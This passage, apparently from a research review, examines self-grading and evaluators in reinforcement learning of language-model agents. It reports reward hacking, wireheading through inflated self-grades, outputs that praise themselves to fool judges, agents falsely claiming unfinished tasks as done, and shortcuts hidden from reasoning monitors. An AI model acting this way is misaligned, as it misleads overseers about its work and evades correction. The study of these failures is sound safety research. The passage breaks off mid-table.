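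Moonshot AI used a similar idea at a much larger scale. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that compares the model's replies in pairs for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The critic applies rubrics, of which some state general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and some were written by people for particular instructions. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to judge replies by training on a mixture of preference datasets.

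Kimi K2's critic keeps learning during training from the policy's current answers to tasks with checkable results. Moonshot hopes that learning to recognise a correct answer in mathematics, for example, will also make the critic better at judging essays. This approach addresses the weakness of r_C, which can't calibrate grades on a task without a score. But it depends on the skill transferring, and a model could become a good judge of proofs while still judging essays poorly.

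*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in merging the roles of actor and judge. It reports that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the actor network judges attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. According to the report, the scores are robust and require only a small, diverse set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning when it evaluates. People still supply some of the standard, so the model does not grade itself unchecked. The self-judged reward affects the released model indirectly, through distillation from more than ten specialist models trained with that reward in separate domains.

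*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an earlier DeepSeek system in which one model both writes mathematical proofs and checks them. The model checks the whole proof because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Training alternates between improving the checking and using it to improve the writing. Another stage, called meta-verification, checks whether the errors the verifier finds are real. For difficult proofs, the developers use more computing power for verification and turn the results into new training labels. With this extra help, the model can be more reliable as an evaluator than as a proof writer.

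Both laboratories use program checks where they can, such as unit tests on code for Kimi K2 and rules or test cases on easily verified tasks for DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, attributes essentially all its gains in this stage to better data and environments, including large numbers of verifiable tasks with reference solutions. The laboratories use self-judging where no score exists, whereas MISE, RePro and *RetroAgent* use self-grades to add detail to a score the task already returns. The success of Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4 is therefore little evidence that grading an agent's steps in hindsight works.

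A frozen copy of the policy is another intermediate case. It starts with the same knowledge and mistakes as the agent, but it doesn't change during training, so its scoring can't become more lenient as the agent changes. The agent can still learn to exploit the copy's mistakes.

A frozen judge would need almost no extra memory in MISE, because Yao and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of added weights. Switching off the added weights recovers the original model, which could then grade the attempts.

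The MISE measurements suggest that using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge would have been a reasonable alternative to uncalibrated self-grading. Training with uncalibrated grades lowered the share of hand-labelled attempts that received readable marks from about 80 to 68 percent, and the marks became slightly less accurate. With MISE's calibration, the readable share rose to 86 percent and accuracy improved, so a frozen judge would have avoided the decline but missed the improvement. All these figures come from one fixed set of attempts, so they don't measure how well the original model would judge a trained agent's attempts, which may look quite different.

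In Light and colleagues' experiment with written explanations, freezing the model that wrote them reduced the agent's performance only slightly, which suggests the same conclusion. But the explanations were used as training text, not as reward, so the effect could be different for grades.

### How external evaluators fail

With a separate evaluator, the agent no longer grades its own actions, but it can still learn to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving.

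Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps to reply as a mental-health counsellor and, in a separate run, to write short stories. The reward model for counselling was fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for stories to the preferences of readers. They measured quality with benchmarks that were not used in training. Their remedy, Dynalize, subtracts penalties from the reward when a response shows habits that the reward model seems to favour.

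| Task and reward | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward-model score did worse on the benchmark. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end of training nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One such reply or story would be harmless, and a judge that scores them one at a time cannot detect the repetition.

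Dynalize instead looks for patterns across responses. Every five steps, GLM-5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their scores and describes any undesirable pattern that training seems to be reinforcing. A smaller model then checks each new response for the listed patterns, and the method deducts half a point for each one found. Because people can read the list, this reward is easier to audit than the reward model's score alone. The list also changes with the policy, but the method can penalise a pattern only after it has appeared.

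Better training data didn't solve the problem. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the known habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the counselling reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 percent. A new policy trained on it again kept scoring higher while its benchmark result rose and then fell, and most of the habits were new. A reward model can therefore have the same accuracy on a fixed test and still have new faults that a policy can exploit. Likewise, the accuracy of MISE's marks on its hand-labelled attempts doesn't rule out such faults.

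These experiments involved conversations and stories, not agents with tools. Extending the counselling task to several replies with a simulated patient didn't prevent the decline. *SeekJudge* trained agents for 75 steps with rewards from several different evaluators, testing them every 15 steps. Test success was lower at the end than at step 15 with each of two outside judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, but rose steadily with rule-based reward. Over-optimisation could explain the two declines, although an evaluator that was noisy from the start might also cause them.

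The *SeekJudge* evaluator did better than the rules at all five tests. So a trained outside judge doesn't have to deteriorate over a run of this length, and it can be a better source of reward than a program. The evaluator may have done better because rule-based checks are strict, as *AgentRewardBench* found. A judge that accepts a valid but unexpected solution lets the agent learn from it.

External evaluators can also go out of date without anyone exploiting them. Liu and colleagues' survey reports that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. An agent creates such differences as it improves, because it stops making the basic mistakes the evaluator learned to recognise and makes subtler ones. Retraining the evaluator on recent attempts can help, but it requires new, reliable labels. With self-evaluation,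 each update to the agent also updates the evaluator, but an update that improves the agent's performance on a task may not improve its ability to judge its own attempts.

A judge may reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that compare two replies and explain their choice. Typically, 20 to 30 percent of the correct choices came with an explanation that was false or missed the main fault. This rarely happened on mathematics problems, where a correct answer is hard to reach by luck, whereas a guess between two replies is right half the time. Marks in MISE are also limited to two options, "Good" and "Bad", so rewarding accurate marks could reinforce lucky guesses too.

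Gemini 2.5 Pro judged explanations more accurately when these researchers gave it a human-written critique for comparison. Unaided, it correctly judged whether an explanation was sound in 36 of 49 cases. When it compared the explanation's main points with those in the critique, it was right in 45. The sample is small, but like *AgentEvolver*'s results with reference solutions, it suggests that an outside judge does better with something reliable to compare against.

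### Self-evaluation against a separate evaluator

The results table for MISE includes a method called "PRM", short for process reward model. Yao and colleagues state that it is equivalent to MISE without r_C, so it is the agent's own uncalibrated grading. They didn't train a separate model on step labels or rollouts. MISE beats this "PRM" by 1.3 to 6.4 points on every set of test tasks where the agent learned anything. That gap measures the value of calibration, but it doesn't show whether self-evaluation outperforms a trained process reward model such as AgentPRM, which wasn't tested.

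GPT-4o graded the hand-labelled cooking actions more accurately than LLaMA3-8B, both before and after MISE. This fits Liu and colleagues' survey, in which models that reason better on mathematics and code also tend to be better judges. A small agent is therefore likely to be a poor judge of the tasks it most needs to learn, and a larger outside judge has an advantage that has little to do with its independence.

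Yeo and colleagues' HINT-SD comes closer to testing the effect on training directly. The agent learned more from GPT-5.4-mini's feedback than from its own, but GPT-5.4-mini was the stronger model, and the comparison didn't equalise the cost of the two evaluators.

MISE, *AgentEvolver* and HINT-SD therefore can't show which evaluator makes better use of a fixed computing budget. A fair test would train the same agent on the same tasks with equal computing, once with its own grades and once with those of a separate judge of the same size, and would include the computing used to train that judge. A third run should spend the whole budget on more attempts with the environment reward alone. That baseline might be hard to beat, since the survey also reports that step-level reward models have no clear advantage over outcome rewards in reinforcement learning, and that their noisier scores can lead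 to severe reward hacking.

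## When the model can raise its own grade

An agent rewarded according to its own grades can increase its reward by doing the task better or by grading itself more generously. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under fairly weak conditions, generous grading earns more reward than doing the task better. They also trained two small language models whose grades determined their reward, and the grades rose well above the quality of the work.

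A model that raises its own grade is wireheading, a kind of reward hacking named after a 1954 experiment in which rats compulsively stimulated electrodes in their own brains. Two grid games in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) show how wireheading differs from other kinds of reward hacking.

In Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction. Agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow. Their reward settled at about 22, while their score for completing laps stayed near zero. The reward worked as designed, but it was a poor proxy for completing laps.

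In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The bucket corrupts the measurement, so using it is wireheading.

A better reward rule would fix Boat Race, but no rule based on how the plants look will work in Tomato Watering while the agent can reach the bucket, which makes dry plants look watered. Letting a model write its own grade creates the same problem, because the model can always raise the grade without doing the task better.

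### An answer and a grade

Africa and Ting reduce self-grading to one decision. The model reads a prompt s and chooses an answer y together with a grade g between 0 and 1:

$$\text{action} = (y, g), \qquad \text{intended reward} = R^*(s, y), \qquad \text{reward paid} = g$$

The answer affects the intended reward but not the reward paid. Their lemma covers a wider class of problems, in which an agent acts over many steps and its reward depends on what it observes. It makes three assumptions:

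- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some wireheading action earns 1 on average, whatever the true state of the task.
- The agent can take that action in every situation.
- Any action that affects the reward only through the task earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1.

An agent that always wireheads earns 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ, its total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. An agent that works on the task for one step and then does whatever pays best earns at most r_task now, plus γ times that same maximum. The gap is

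$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \Big(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8. The agent loses at least 0.2 in reward for each step of honest work, whatever the value of γ.

Self-grading meets all three conditions as long as the model's work is imperfect, because the model can always give itself a 1. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades. It doesn't determine whether the answers get better or worse, because a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward if both are graded 1.

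The lemma also leaves out the KL penalty, but a penalty of ordinary size would hardly restrain a model whose reward is its own grade. With the weight of 0.1 that MISE mostly uses, the ratio of the probability of a 1.0 grade to that of a 0.2 grade is about 3,000 times as high under the best policy as under the reference model.

### Three ways to reward the same model

Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In conditions that included a grade, the model wrote it in a separate step after the answer.

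The three conditions differ in whether the model grades itself and whether the grade counts. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the measured accuracy.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Inflation on summaries | Inflation on film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | no | the outside score | | |
| Honest | yes | the outside score | 0.55 | zero or below |
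| Selfgrade | yes | the model's grade | 0.92 | 0.20 |

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Because Honest and Selfgrade use the same grading prompt, the difference between them comes from rewarding the model for its grade rather than from asking for it.

That difference is 0.37, much smaller than the headline figure of 0.92. The model overrated its summaries even when it gained nothing by doing so. ROUGE probably exaggerates this baseline overrating, because it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. A model that graded such a summary 0.75 would count as badly overconfident.

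Inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, so it can be higher on tasks where the model scores poorly. That may be enough to explain why inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks, though Africa and Ting suggest the reason is that an honest grade looks less promising there. If the model gave every answer full marks on the film review sentiment task, an inflation of 0.20 would mean that it classified 80 percent of the reviews correctly. The lower inflation on that task is therefore not clear evidence that the model was less prone to inflating its grades.

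Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, probably because nothing was training the skill away. Once every grade is close to 1, the grade no longer exceeds its running average, so the advantage shrinks to zero and the answers stop changing. Africa and Ting read the result as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but the Selfgrade condition gives no reward for the task.

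The experiment differs greatly from hindsight grading of agents. The models are small, they answer in one turn, and they receive no new information between the answer and the grade. An agent in MISE or *RetroAgent* also earns an environment reward. If the grade is added to that reward, the best policy is to do the task as well as possible and then give itself full marks, so the collapse in Llama's summaries might not occur. The agent would still lose the information the grades were meant to provide, and the grades could distort its actions if longer attempts earn more of them.

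### Which words the reward trains

Whether a model can benefit from grading itself generously depends on which reward the training program applies to the tokens of the grade. Suppose the model marks an action "Good" with probability p, and the action is good with probability q. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model, on average, toward or away from writing "Good", measured as the slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of p.

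| What the words of the grade earn | Average push towards "Good" |
| --- | --- |
| 1 for "Good", −1 for "Bad" | 2p(1 − p) |
| 1 for a correct grade, −1 for a wrong one | (2q − 1) × 2p(1 − p) |
| the task score, whatever the grade | 0 |
| nothing | 0 |

In the top row, the push toward writing "Good" is positive for every action, including the worst. It is 0.48 at p = 0.6 and approaches zero only when the model marks nearly everything good. Rewarding accuracy instead multiplies the push by 2q − 1. At the same p, an action with a 20 percent chance of being good (q = 0.2) gets a push of −0.29, so the model learns to write "Bad".

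The Honest condition belongs in the third row. Despite its name, it never rewarded the model for being honest. Africa and Ting's program applied the task reward to the tokens of both the answer and the grade, but a given answer earned the same reward whatever grade followed. The updates to the grade therefore cancel on average, although any single update moves the grade at random.

The methods for agents fall in different rows. Self-Guide, which grades each step during the attempt, seems to be in the top row while its labels earn reward, because GRPO reinforces the labels along with everything else the agent writes. This could be one reason rewarding them from the start worked worse than using them only as advice. Zhu's bonus for database agents rewards accuracy. *RetroAgent* is meant to do the same, but its published formula rewards only correctly reported successes. RePro gives no reward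 for a high hindsight estimate. MISE could belong in either of the top two rows, depending on whether the program applies the process reward to the marks.

A zero in the table doesn't guarantee stable grades, because updates to the commands can still change the grades through the shared weights. A frozen grader avoids this.

### Impressing a later reader

Even if the grader is frozen, the agent can still raise its grade by improving the record of its actions without improving the result. The grader evaluates the actions only through that record, which the agent helps to write, and training reinforces whatever actions the grader grades highly.

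Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) came close to testing this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, and used the same base model to judge the predictions. The judge compared each prediction with the person's real reply and scored it for similar meaning and completeness, with a maximum total of 2.

| Training | Judge's score after training | Average log-probability of the real reply | How often people preferred the model's reply to the real one |
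| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | | −1.72 | 47.25% |

The judge's scores kept rising, but the replies filled with needless affirmations and tangential details. Two annotators compared 100 samples without knowing which replies were real, and never preferred a reply from a judge-trained model. Letting the model reason first raised the judge's score further but made the predictions worse. These results cover only single replies, but they show that an actor can exploit a judge with the same starting weights even when the judge has the right answer.

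An actor can also write a favorable verdict into its own answer. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions and used Qwen3-32B to score the answers against a list of criteria. In one training recipe, the model first imitated answers that a larger model had written to satisfy those criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2 percent of its answers contained phrases that referred to the criteria or praised the answer. The judge gave full marks to one such answer, which described a physics derivation instead of providing it as requested, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, and ended by stating that it met the criteria.

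The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for such claims. The recipe's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. An alternative recipe began by matching the larger model's token probabilities on the student's own answers. Its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, and 1.7 percent of its answers had contained the phrases. A clearer instruction can therefore expose this trick, but someone has to notice the trick before they can write the instruction.

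Customer-service agents can make such claims in their closing message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service attempts by agents from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by claiming a success that the database contradicted, such as a refund it never issued. Outside judges rated attempts with this kind of language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

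Advani tried five judges and several prompts, including one that removed the agent's closing message, one that removed everything the agent had written, and one that added the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the agent's confident language didn't make the judges reliable, so that language can't be the whole problem. The judges were also poor at working out from the tool outputs what had changed. With a different set of agents, where the record contained only calls to apps, judges tended to mistake a long list of calls for a finished task.

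None of these agents had trained against the judges, so the study measures a weakness in the judges but not whether agents would learn to exploit it. If the judges' scores had been the reward, though, an agent could easily have raised its reward by ending with a confident message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the same attempts with a score of 0.83, which suggests that the record contained clues the judges weren't using.

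The agent can also change the observations themselves. Without training on Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini earned an average of 13.26 points for plants that looked watered and 3.41 for plants that actually were. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao's prompt didn't explain the goal, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini meant to cheat. Whatever the intention, the record of an attempt with the bucket shows a row of watered plants, and a hindsight evaluator that doesn't know what the bucket does has no reason to mark the attempt down.

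How easily a model can raise its own grade depends on what its evaluator reads. MISE's agents reply only with commands to a game they can't tamper with, so they have little opportunity to persuade the evaluator. RePro's evaluator reads the progress estimates that the agent wrote along the way, so an agent that reports 90 percent could sway the evaluator toward that number. *RetroAgent*'s evaluator chooses the subtasks it uses to measure completion, so it could also raise the score by listing easy ones.

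*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns of that last problem in a method where a model writes its own criteria and then an answer, and earns reward when the answer meets them. The model could earn this reward by writing a few trivial criteria. As a safeguard, the paper proposes rewarding output in which a program can find both the criteria and the answer, but trivial criteria would pass that check as easily as demanding ones. Another reward, which compares the answer with criteria from an outside dataset, does more to keep the answer useful, but the model can still write trivial criteria to earn the reward for meeting its own.

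### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

A frozen judge can still support long training if the reward is harder to exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with the original Qwen3-4B as the judge. The judge compared two stories on one criterion at a time instead of scoring them, and each story's reward was the fraction of the other stories in its group that it beat. If every comparison has one winner, the group's average reward is always one half, so the model can't raise that average by exploiting the judge.

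A story can still win by appealing to the judge's preferences. When the researchers trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the weight.

| Reward | Wins against the original model |
| --- | --- |
| Scores on a fixed list of criteria | 57.5% |
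| Comparisons on a fixed list | 69.6% |
| Scores with criteria added over time | 55.7% |
| Comparisons with criteria added over time | 73.9% |

GPT-5.2 judged these contests. Three professional annotators also preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time. Most of the improvement on fiction came from comparing, but on health questions, where the criteria are easier to check, most of it came from adding criteria over time.

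This is good evidence that a model's own judgement can improve its work for more than 1,000 steps without an outside score. The method has not yet been tested on agents, though Motwani and colleagues describe a version for long tasks that would judge each stage separately. Comparing whole attempts at the same task would be straightforward, but comparing single steps would be harder because two attempts soon reach different situations.

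### Paying separately for an honest report

OpenAI has tried rewarding the model's self-report separately from its answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model completes a task and is then asked for a "confession", in which it lists the objectives a good answer should have met, states whether its answer met each one, and notes any doubts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and gets more for admitting it.

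The judge is another language model, so the model could try to deceive it as well. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a coding model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests, so fooling the tests earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but an admission that points to the trick gives the judge something specific to check. Honesty earns more reward if that admission convinces the judge more than half the time.

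One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing violations in the answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet the share of violations they admitted rose to nearly 100 percent.

In other tests, training mostly changed how the model reported bad behaviour that had really happened. It more often stated that it had failed an objective and less often that it was unsure. That is useful, but the model may have been reporting more thoroughly rather than lying less. Confessions were also less reliable when the model had misunderstood the task than when it had knowingly broken a rule. Many of an agent's mistakes are misunderstandings. For example, the player who fries an already fried pepper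 doesn't know there is a mistake to confess until the next observation arrives.

A confession never lowers the reward for the task, whereas a grade in MISE is meant to change the reward for the actions. A training program that deducted reward for every confessed shortcut could still train the confession for honesty alone. But it would also train the agent to avoid shortcuts it would confess, either by taking no shortcuts or by taking ones its confession would miss.

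Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect. In a small training run separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

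The result shows that penalising an admission can remove the admission and leave the behaviour. It isn't direct evidence about self-grades, because nobody asked this model to grade itself, and it doesn't test a report with its own reward for honesty. A hindsight evaluator that reads the agent's reasoning and lowers the grade when it openly discusses a shortcut would put similar pressure on that reasoning, even if the program never trained the words of the grade. Hiding the reasoning from the evaluator would remove the pressure but leave the evaluator with less information.

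The more drastic remedy is to keep the grade out of the reward. Africa and Ting's Honest condition did this and eliminated inflation on arithmetic and film reviews, but not on summaries. However, this also removes the step-by-step reward that the grades were meant to supply. Self-evaluation can still help in other ways, since Self-Guide's labels helped as advice and Light and colleagues' explanations helped as training text.

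A model's verdict on its own work can be badly wrong even when the verdict earns no reward. Advani's second set of agents, which ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, had to record whether they had succeeded. They recorded "success" for 1,425 of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a recorded verdict. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades without being rewarded for it, if it understood that people use the grades to decide whether to deploy it. Their experiment could not detect that motive, and the two models they trained are probably too weak to have it.

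## Mistakes that the actor and the evaluator share

A model can reinforce its own mistakes even without inflating its grades. If it misjudges an action as useful, it takes the action during an attempt and, for the same reason, marks it good when it rereads the attempt. Training then makes the action more likely.

An ordinary accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, of which 50 are useful, and the model mistakes ten of the useless ones for useful. If the agent takes only actions it believes are useful, it chooses among 60, ten of which are useless. When the same model acts as the evaluator, it judges 90 of the 100 actions correctly but misses all ten mistakes the agent can make. A separate evaluator that also misjudges ten useless actions, but a random ten of the 50, would catch eight of those mistakes on average.

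### The inventory check

In the cooking game, LLaMA3-8B marked the inventory command good 81 percent of the time, so the command would earn an average grade of 0.62 even if it never helped. Training favours an action only if it earns more than the alternatives. Without calibration, the model marked at most 60 percent of all its actions good, for an average grade of at most 0.2. If it still marked the inventory command good at the same rate, each use of the command earned at least 0.42 more than the average action, or 0.21 at the half weight that MISE gives to r_P.

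The environment reward does little to correct this. In the tomato attempt, adding the idle check lowers the cookbook step's r_E from 0.33 to 0.14, but the check itself has an r_E of 0.33, so the total rises slightly. An extra step does lower the total in an attempt that scores few points, because most steps then have a negative r_E.

Yao and colleagues measured how often the agent used the command. The last column converts their percentages into checks per attempt, assuming a typical length of 19 steps:

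| LLaMA3-8B | Share of actions | Checks per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8.51% | 1.6 |
| Trained on uncalibrated self-grades | 24.28% | 4.6 |
| Trained with MISE | 14.34% | 2.7 |

Calibration prevented about two-thirds of the increase, although r_C contains no information about which action the model is overrating. Yao and colleagues attribute a significant drop in performance relative to MISE to the habit. The uncalibrated agent still scored about a point higher than plain PPO on the test games, apparently because the other grades were useful enough to make up for the wasted turns.

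### How accurate the grades were

The same pattern might hold for other commands, but Yao and colleagues published a breakdown only for this one. Their test on 764 hand-labelled actions measures the grading as a whole:

| Model | Attempts with readable marks | Accuracy of those marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B before training | 79.55% | 67.28% |
| after PPO | 75.00% | 68.13% |
| after uncalibrated self-grading | 68.18% | 65.91% |
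| after MISE | 86.36% | 72.33% |
| GPT-4o | 97.73% | 85.22% |

The drop from 67.28 to 65.91 percent is too small to mean much, because each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points. The improvement under MISE is about twice the error of the difference, so it is more likely to be real. Each model's accuracy also covers only the attempts for which it gave a readable grade. If the attempts that the weaker graders failed to grade readably were harder, the table understates how much less accurate those graders are.

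These figures don't distinguish between praising a useless action and condemning a useful one. The marks given during training suggest that praising useless actions was the more common error, because the uncalibrated agent gave itself much higher marks than the calibrated one but completed less of its tasks.

### How much noise of this size matters

If the evaluator's mistakes were random, an accuracy of 67 percent would be tolerable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty graders, gives the strength of the remaining learning signal as

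$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes J as the distance between a checker's decisions and random guessing. If LLaMA3-8B made mistakes equally often on useful and useless actions, its J would be about 0.35 before training and 0.45 after MISE, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o. An agent would learn the right things from any of these evaluators, but more slowly from the weaker ones.

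Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because an agent can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models to add and subtract decimals with deliberate faults in the program that checked their answers. With a perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
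| --- | --- |
| Random mistakes | slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | collapses to near zero |

The two words had different effects because they encouraged different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model added the word to otherwise sound reasoning. With "python", it wrote a program and then made up its output. Further experiments with three-word phrases showed the same pattern. Rewarding a common phrase caused collapse if answers containing it were usually worse than average, but only a plateau if they were better. Rare phrases that accompanied bad answers tended to disappear.

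The inventory check was already common before training, so the agent had many chances to be wrongly rewarded for it. But the check only wastes a turn, whereas making up an answer ruins the task. This may be why the uncalibrated agent still improved a little. If the model had overrated a destructive action, such as frying food that was already fried, the damage could have been much worse.

An evaluator's error rate before training doesn't reliably predict such outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the model trained against it ended up worse. A figure like 67 percent therefore isn't enough to judge whether an evaluator is safe to train against.

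Wrongly rejecting good work did less harm than wrongly approving bad work. When a checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, so the error only delayed training. This makes some common grading errors less worrying. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded the steps of written reasoning and systematically underrated long steps and late ones. For steps near the end that restated earlier material, its approval rate was 43.9 points too low. An agent trained on such grades might learn to cut its work short, but the grades would not reward it for useless actions.

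### Drift during training

An evaluator that starts out accurate can become less accurate as the agent learns. In *RetroAgent*'s shopping runs, the untrained evaluator's accuracy fell steadily while the agent improved. The trained evaluator started out less accurate, but its accuracy stayed steady apart from an early dip.

Unfamiliar attempts could explain the decline, as they can for outside reward models. A better agent's failures look more like successes. For example, it might choose the right product and colour but overlook the size, and an evaluator that can catch cruder mistakes may miss this one.

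However, *RetroAgent*'s untrained evaluator was given the outcome in its prompt, so it could be right about success or failure just by repeating it, however unfamiliar the attempt was. Its decline therefore looks more like forgetting, in which training the model to shop weakened its ability to follow the reflection prompt. Yao and colleagues suggest that forgetting is why uncalibrated training made LLaMA3-8B's marks worse. The readable share also fell under plain PPO, which used no grades, though only by two of the 44 attempts.

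An evaluator's accuracy can also fall without any loss of skill if the mix of successful and failed attempts changes. An evaluator that recognises 90 percent of failures but only 60 percent of successes is right in 84 percent of cases when the agent succeeds 20 percent of the time, but in only 66 percent when the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time.

Researchers could separate these causes by having the original model and the current one grade the same recent attempts. If the original graded more accurately, the change in weights would be the cause. If both graded poorly, the attempts would have become harder to judge. Neither MISE nor *RetroAgent* includes this test.

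### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also overrate an action because it recognises its own style. This bias is hard to measure. As *Play Favorites* (2025) notes, a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, so recent experiments control for quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. This held even for models whose answers were among the weakest. But this apparent favouritism may partly come from errors that affect both answering and judging, since a model that is wrong about a drug will include the mistake in its answer and then prefer the answer that agrees with it.

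Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model, so that any drop in votes would measure favouritism. On average, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments remained after this replacement.

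Their results for the Qwen2.5 family on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, show how the two problems change with model size:

| Model size | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
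| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger models made fewer wrong choices, but a larger share of those reflected real favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a bias that familiar wording couldn't fully explain. This bias was stronger when the judge recognised an answer as its own, especially on coding tasks.

For a small agent like LLaMA3-8B, favouritism towards its own answers is probably a minor problem. The main danger in self-evaluation is that the judge cannot recognise a bad answer, whoever wrote it. Another model of similar ability may be just as likely to accept one.

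### Overconfidence about finished work

Coding agents show how large the resulting errors can be. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished code change and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where random guessing would score 0.5.

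| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after review | Separation before the attempt | Separation after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
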